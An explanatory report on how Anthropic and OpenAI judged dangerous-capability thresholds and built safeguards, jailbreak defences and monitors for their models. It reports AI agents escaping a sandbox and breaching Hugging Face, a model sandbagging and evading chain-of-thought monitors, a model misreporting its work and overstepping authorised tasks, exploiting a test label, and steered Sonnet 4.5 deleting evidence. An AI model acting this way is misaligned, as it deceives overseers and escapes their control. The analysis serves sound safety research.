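On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having determined whether the model had reached the threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) quotes a more alarming remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". His remark is compatible with Anthropic not having determined whether the model had reached the threshold, but it is easy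 to mistake for a finding that it had.

### What the safeguards had to achieve

The ASL-3 deployment standard requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely paths by which a model could help someone get a weapon and to put significant obstacles in them. Anthropic acknowledged that the phrase could be read more strictly, as requiring protection against every path or complete protection against the likely ones, but considered this disproportionate.

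After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably bypass a model's restrictions across a whole subject, rather than on tricks that extract a single answer. It accepted that its protection was weaker against anyone who needed only a little help.

The table lists the seven deployment criteria and the four security criteria, with the main measures that Anthropic offered for each.

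| Criterion | Main measures | What the evidence concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment: threat modelling | Consultation with biosecurity experts | Attackers and their needs |
| Deployment: defence in depth | Refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence | Prompts and answers |
| Deployment: red-teaming | Public challenge, tests before release, bug bounty | Success rate of attacks |
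| Deployment: rapid remediation | Retraining classifiers on variants of reported jailbreaks | Success rate after retraining |
| Deployment: monitoring | Offline classifiers, bug bounty, threat intelligence | Use of the model |
| Deployment: trusted users | Vetting before any exemption, then continued monitoring | Customers |
| Deployment: third-party environments | The same classifiers and access rules on partners' platforms | Partners' systems |
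| Security: threat modelling | Lists of attackers, assets and routes of attack; simulated attacks | Attackers and company systems |
| Security: frameworks | Limits on outbound data, two-party authorisation, approved software only, logging | Company systems and staff |
| Security: audits | Certification, outside reviews, penetration testing | Company systems |
| Security: third-party environments | Equivalent controls at partners | Partners' systems |

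Anthropic could meet all of these criteria without knowing how Opus 4 stores or uses what it has learned about biology. A classifier can block a dangerous answer regardless of the computation that produced it, and a limit on outbound data applies to model weights as it would to any other large file.

### Filters, monitoring and repair

Most of the protection comes from Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that scan user prompts and Opus 4's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses into prohibited ones, acceptable ones related to the threat, and plainly harmless ones. Anthropic then generated artificial prompts and answers for each category and trained the classifiers to block only the prohibited kind. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

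The main evidence for this method came from a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers, which guarded against chemical weapons questions. Of 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. However, the classifiers that Anthropic deployed with Opus 4 were smaller and were meant to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic warned that they might therefore be less robust than these results imply.

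Tests of the newer classifiers were encouraging but narrower. Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce about 10,000 prompts, and the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. They also caught every query in a set from an internal uplift trial. But Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming found several jailbreaks that worked at least partly. The company said it had effective fixes for all of them.

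Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice much. It divided 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The first group had only the internet, the second also had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The second group did significantly better than the other two. The third did no better than the first, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. This jailbreak appears to have made the model's answers worse, but with eight people in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would also degrade the answers.

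The remaining layers are designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Offline monitors check conversations afterwards, so they can be slower and more powerful than the real-time classifiers. The bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for others. When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations of it and trains the classifiers on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with false alarms on one set of biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

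Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4 could still be jailbroken despite these layers. It expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or roughly 36 to 73 days a year. The standard allowed for this because it required significant obstacles and quick repair.

Anthropic came closest to using internal evidence in a list of steps it might take if the defences proved too weak. One step was to add "classifiers run on model internals", meaning filters that read the model's activations as well as its text. Anthropic described the steps as examples, not commitments.

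### Security and the late change to the standard

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to meet the security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Most of the controls follow established practice at other security-conscious companies. For example, employees who want access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its staff worked on security, within the standard's expected range of 5–10%.

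The limits on outbound data are more unusual. Because a model's weights are so large, capping the rate at which data can leave can make copying them out slow enough to give the security team time to notice. A hypothetical terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy at one megabyte per second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it still had to lower them before they would have this effect.

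On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The day after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). Anthropic considered the change minor. According to Greenblatt, the company reasoned that theft of model weights matters little to the danger from amateurs seeking weapons or to the danger at the AI R&D-4 capability threshold.

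Greenblatt doubted both the reasoning behind the change and its size. Outsiders could not tell how many employees the exemption covered, and it might include much of the technical staff. Criminal groups often take over employees' accounts, so the exemption could weaken protection against attackers the safeguards were still meant to stop. Someone might also steal the model for commercial reasons, and copies could then reach amateurs. He considered theft especially serious for models that can speed up AI research, because a less careful developer could use a stolen one.

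Greenblatt also said Anthropic had possibly broken its old rule. This would be the case if, before 14 May, the company already could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed and its protections met only the new wording. He had no proof of this and described ways the company might have complied, such as temporary measures too burdensome to keep. He also thought the immediate danger was fairly low and most other companies' safety policies were worse. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably falls short of the narrowed standard too. The essay interprets that standard as still requiring Anthropic to withstand corporate espionage teams.

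Anthropic redefined a security criterion about a week before relying on it. An interpretability criterion in the same voluntary policy would have been just as easy to change.

### Ruling out ASL-4

Before using ASL-3, Anthropic had to determine that Opus 4 did not need stronger protections, which meant placing it below both CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and AI R&D-4. Because Anthropic was confident that the model was below AI R&D-4, it also did not have to make an affirmative case about misalignment, the only requirement in its policy that might have led it to present evidence from the model's internals.

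In the biological evaluations, one specialist spent two days questioning versions of Opus 4 without safeguards and found them about as capable as an unguarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the threshold score. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic treated this result as weak evidence, because a series of small increases can take models past a threshold without any single increase looking alarming.

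Anthropic used programming and research exercises to test Opus 4's ability to do AI research. The model scored 0.355 on a suite modelled on the company's own research, well under the 0.6 at which closer scrutiny would begin. None of the four staff members who tried it on their own work thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. But on one exercise it made code run about 73 times faster, a record for that test. It also passed a test for a lower checkpoint in 15 of 46 attempts (about 33%), above Anthropic's limit of 20%, and the company retired that test as no longer useful for ruling anything out.

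All of this evidence is behavioural, and some of it was puzzling. Opus 4 did worse on the research suite than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 0.440. Anthropic's policy required an explanation, and the company suggested that it had tuned the prompts for the older model, but said it was still investigating. For the biology exercises, staff studied whether failures came from poor long-term reasoning, gaps in knowledge or trouble using tools. This is a kind of explanation, but it is based on the model's work rather than its internal computations.

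Anthropic was probably right to rule out ASL-4, since most scores were well below the ASL-4 thresholds and the human judgements were consistent with them. The British and American institutes also tested Opus 4 before release. Lovely complained that Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 without publishing the detailed warning-sign tests it promised in 2023. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

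### An open question

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether Opus 4 reached the ASL-3 weapons threshold. It corrected the system card in July and September 2025 but left the model's status as "not yet determined". Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, on an updated version of the model, lists further automated ASL-3 tests alongside tests to rule out ASL-4. Once the protections were running, Anthropic had little practical need for an answer, because the only thing it could have changed was to let Anthropic remove them if Opus 4 was below the threshold.

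The case also does not show how Opus 4 compared with other companies' models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. A developer that runs no trial cannot get a borderline result from one, so the announcement may reflect Anthropic's testing as much as its model. The case shows that a developer could release a model after failing to rule out a dangerous capability and satisfying itself on eleven safeguard criteria, none of which required evidence about the model's internals. It is unclear whether such evidence would have settled the model's status, because the threshold depends on what a novice can achieve with the model's help, and even a full account of the model's computations would not explain the novice's part.

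## Later threshold crossings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and complete tasks on its own. OpenAI took a similar precaution to Anthropic's and treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry. High is the lower of the two levels in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. High is therefore close to the weapons threshold that Anthropic could not rule out Opus 4 had crossed.

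OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and more security controls. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI has since retired the tests it used to assess High cyber capability because newer models score too close to the maximum, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was still High, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first to reach Critical.

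### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. After more tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that it believed Astra met the threshold. Anthropic left the equivalent question about Opus 4 open.

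Some test scores were less informative than they looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. But Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

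The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, told it to break in, and supervised without offering any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. In a separate exercise, it started from an ordinary user account and took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

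The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while OpenAI describes successes against two, so Astra had arguably not quite met the first condition. OpenAI does not say which of the threshold's two conditions it relied on.

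Even so, this is much firmer evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4. A working attack on the official release of a browser proves that the model can attack that browser, so explaining Astra's internal computations would have added little to the case for calling it Critical.

### What Critical required during development

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release them, and calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Such a model could do damage from within the company's systems without a malicious user.

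OpenAI already had an example of this from July 2026, when agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident influenced what OpenAI did next.

On 7 August OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, which required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted model weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that some training and evaluation of Astra met the rules but that a significant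 number of jobs were still on hold.

OpenAI therefore slowed Astra's development but did not stop it. This seems compatible with the framework, which requires the company to specify adequate safeguards but not to stop every job until all the safeguards are finished. A developer can thus satisfy the rule fairly quickly by writing down what it intends to do.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. These pauses are weaker evidence of the threshold's effect, because OpenAI attributes them both to the Hugging Face incident and to the possibility that Astra was Critical.

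Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations before OpenAI employees could use it widely as a coding assistant, and OpenAI restricted its use for an initial period. This requirement has the form of a set standard, the strongest kind, because a model that failed would not go into general use inside the company. But OpenAI describes its alignment evaluations as tests of behaviour.

### Safeguards at release

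Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards addressed misuse and theft. For Astra, OpenAI intended its safeguards to cover both misuse and harmful actions the model might take without authorisation. The safeguards for this crossing therefore had to address misalignment, the danger for which evidence from inside a model matters most.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and checks on users' activity over time to reduce misuse. In tests with known types of cyber jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write attacks, and the company says it has put mitigations in place.

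Access limits provide much of the remaining protection. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write an attack demonstrating a flaw, compared with 92% with the access that the company grants to verified defenders. The standard product still has the ability, but the safeguards keep most people from using it.

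OpenAI relies mainly on training to keep Astra from taking unauthorised actions. It also runs a monitor that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs at the same time as the model, so harm may occur before it steps in. Some requests that developers send through OpenAI's API carry no lasting identifier, and the monitor can flag these but not stop them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that false alarms could also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

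OpenAI's main evidence that the training had worked was behavioural. The company took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and added honeypots, tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a different simulation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. The two results are compatible, because a model can avoid one kind of misbehaviour and still engage in another, but they show that one clean result is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its system card to state that an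 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### A detector that reads activations

One of OpenAI's safeguards does use evidence from inside the model. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a monitoring system whose first stage uses activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

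OpenAI requires this monitoring when it trains models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol through reinforcement learning with tools, and when it evaluates such models with tools. After finding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI has made part of its training depend on classifiers that read a model's internals, which is an exception to the pattern set by Opus 4. Anthropic's ASL-3 report had listed such classifiers only as something the company might add if its other defences proved too weak. OpenAI's rule resembles the feature alarms in Anthropic's *Three Sketches*.

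The exception is narrow, however. The detectors are probes, and nobody has to explain why a pattern appears. An alarm leads to a review of what the model wrote and did. OpenAI has not said that Astra's activations must meet any standard before training continues or the model goes on sale. A model that never triggers the probes may still have an aim they were not built to detect.

Misuse filters use the same technique. OpenAI first deployed activation classifiers for this purpose with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. If the pattern of activations suggests that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check on the text. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

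There is some evidence that the monitoring system as a whole works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the system by replaying the record of the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind, and the result does not show how much the activation classifiers contributed.

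A real incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Mint, it then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. That was much slower than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's procedure for the most serious alerts.

### The levels OpenAI ruled out

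OpenAI also judged Astra High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. The table gives the biological results. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated its score on the four tests for High with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
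|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | High | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | High | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
| Packaging of a viral shell | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
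| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with human participants might still change this conclusion. On one of the three, the multiple-choice test, Astra's raw score was below the threshold, and it passed only when OpenAI credited it with about 16 of the 60 questions that it had declined to answer properly. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

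OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical rests on tests that are harder to interpret. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. In an older test that OpenAI has since retired, models had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked. By reading transcripts, OpenAI found that some earlier versions of Astra had inferred that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

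Astra scored 78.05% on an AI self-improvement test based on real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. The company reports that this was below its High threshold.

All of these conclusions assume that Astra was doing its best, but results in the system card give reason to doubt this. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor detected none. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

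AISI's tests support the same conclusion. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When told to follow a rule about what its chain of thought should contain, Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. A monitor that reads written reasoning is less useful when a model can do more without writing it out and can control what it writes. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

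Transformer, a publication about AI, concluded from the system card that researchers can't understand or confidently control Astra's abilities. That conclusion goes somewhat further than OpenAI's findings. A monitor with access to Astra's actions and reasoning caught every attack on the honeypots and every attempt to solve a hard maths problem secretly, although it missed some sabotage in programming work. Astra was following instructions in the sandbagging tests, and OpenAI does not report that it sandbagged without being told to.

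A successful attack proves that a model has an ability, but a low score shows that it lacks one only if the model was trying. Internal evidence would therefore have been most useful for the levels OpenAI ruled out, where it might have helped to show whether Astra was holding back. OpenAI says the results make it important to develop ways of auditing alignment beyond reading the chain of thought, but it released the model without waiting for such methods.

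### Critical models after Astra

OpenAI released two more Critical models in the next two months. In October, it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which operates desktop software, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, though the benchmark does not cover hacking and OpenAI still recommends Astra for the most complex programming. The release makes a model above the Critical threshold cheaply available to a wide public.

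GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, went only to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. They also used it to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High for cybersecurity.

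The same rating therefore led to very different access. This is reasonable because OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber for work that it trains its general models to refuse. But readers can infer little from a Critical rating alone about who can use a model. Refusals, classifiers and monitors protect the public from Terra.

### The release that alignment tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. No capability threshold prompted the decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) explains that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the new model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

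Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was also less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. The two findings may be connected, since a model that persists when a task is hard may also persist when it lacks permission.

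OpenAI stopped the release because of behavioural evidence. Evaluators can find that a model misreports its work by comparing its account with a log of its actions, without examining its activations. Neither Rai nor Mint gives the scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the standard beforehand. A developer without a binding rule could have released the model anyway, and OpenAI deserves some credit for holding it back.

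The case is also limited evidence for behavioural tests, which worked here because the model misbehaved while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's findings about Astra's ability to hide its reasoning make it harder to assume that later models will also misbehave during testing.

OpenAI's process has since become more formal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and reviews each model's safety before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It also relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

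Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside organisations would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability. This could bring evidence from inside its models into OpenAI's decisions, but it is a weaker step than making a model's release depend on what the specialists find.

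### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, the threshold that would have required the company to write an affirmative case about misalignment. It acknowledged that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying solely on those assessments, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model on the same day.

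Anthropic applied the next level of safeguards to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed a weapons threshold. With Opus 4.6, it was unsure about a research threshold, so it wrote much of the argument that a crossing would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed the threshold. This may differ little in practice from a required report, but a voluntary report does not have to meet the same criteria.

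Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has judged that its leading models of 2026 reach the lower threshold but not the higher one. The lower threshold covers weapons that already exist and is close to the old threshold for Opus 4. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones.

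The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model would reach it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the world's few hundred relevant specialists. Anthropic would then extend its protections to more kinds of use and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

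The threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings bears more directly on whether anyone understands the models. Anthropic expects it to apply first to AI systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work. Such a system might influence how the company trains its successors, or tamper with evidence about their safety. The threshold is low in one sense, because it requires only that the system could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage if directed towards it.

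Anthropic's policy alone does not show whether any current model has crossed this threshold, because the table that defines the threshold lists no models. Declaring the threshold crossed would add little to Anthropic's obligations, since the company's plan for it relies on Risk Reports that it has to publish anyway.

The recommended argument can also be easy to make at first. Anthropic says that while the risk is merely plausible, a developer may rely heavily on the limits of what its models can do. The company expects to keep meeting its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

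### How the cases compare

The table sets out the main decisions, including two that were not crossings.

| Model | Threshold | Kind of decision | Main evidence | Main safeguards or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution | Models approaching the threshold | Stronger safeguards and security, planned from June |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Precaution | Cyber capability tests | Refusals, classifiers, detection of misuse |
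| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | Ruled out with difficulty | Partly subjective assessments | Voluntary sabotage report |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Judged to have reached it | Working attacks on real software | Secure development, refusals, monitors, activation classifiers, limited access |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution | Three of four tests above the threshold | Refusals, monitors, activation classifiers, vetted access |
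| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None | Release shelved | Tests of honesty and of staying within scope | Model withheld |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Judged to have reached it | OpenAI's assessment | Astra's protections, wide release |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Judged to have reached it | Unknown flaws in Firefox and Linux | Small group of vetted customers |

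No developer in these cases had to explain a model's internal workings before releasing it. The activation classifiers come closest to such a requirement, but they arrived with GPT-5.6, after OpenAI had already treated models as High in two fields. OpenAI brought them into the training process at least as much because of a security incident as because of the thresholds.

The cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own thresholds, and the decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic do not establish that the other three companies' models have stayed below those thresholds or that those companies apply the same safeguards.

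## What developers learned from models' internals before release

Anthropic examined its models' internals before release even though no rule required it to. It started with a small trial on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and within about a year its system cards regularly included such examinations. The findings affected how the company trained and tested later models, but there is little sign that they affected whether it released the model being examined.

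For Opus 4, Anthropic ran its first broad alignment assessment, a search for hidden goals, deception and attempts to hide dangerous abilities. Almost all of it was behavioural. Staff interviewed the model, gave it opportunities to misbehave and read samples of its work from training. The assessment also included "lightweight interpretability pilots". Anthropic lists these among the methods that turned up no sign of dangerous hidden goals, but doesn't explain what they involved. The assessment left out most of the interpretability tools that the company expected to become important in such audits.

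A behavioural assessment is informative only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. In 414 simulated conversations with Opus 4, a classifier found only five in which the model may have recognised that the setting was artificial. Within four months, the problem of models recognising tests had become much more apparent.

### Inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 artificial scenarios that each gave it a chance to do something seriously wrong. The model never did, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that the situation looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave after saying this, so the result might have overstated how well Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use. Discarding those scenarios would not have solved the problem if the model also recognised some tests without saying so.

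Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers looked for this unspoken recognition. As far as the company knew, nobody had audited a frontier language model's internals in this way before its release.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then compared an early snapshot with the finished model to see which features had become more active on the same tests. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety were among those that had increased most. For the 100 scenarios, they measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. Activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

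A second comparison used the model's outputs. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers generated text from the adjusted scores

*amplified = new + α(new − old)*

where *new* comes from Sonnet 4.5 and *old* from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to −1 gives Sonnet 4. Setting it to 1 exaggerates whatever changed between them. The exaggerated model called the scenarios tests more often and often sooner. In one case Sonnet 4.5 worked through a set of company emails without comment, while the exaggerated version noticed that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it.

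These comparisons showed that signs of recognition had grown stronger, but not whether those signs influenced the model's behavior. To find out, the researchers chose 14 directions in the space of the model's activations. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and the other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then inhibited each direction, pushing the activations the opposite way at every token while the model worked on a test.

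| Test | Unaltered Sonnet 4.5 remarks on a test | Unaltered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves after inhibition | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the 100 scenarios, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model remark on tests less often. Only some of these inhibitions led to misbehaviour, mostly in 1–5% of scenarios. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random features with equal force, and the model never misbehaved.

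In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The unaltered model refused and did not mention a test. After the researchers inhibited an internal direction associated with being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal.

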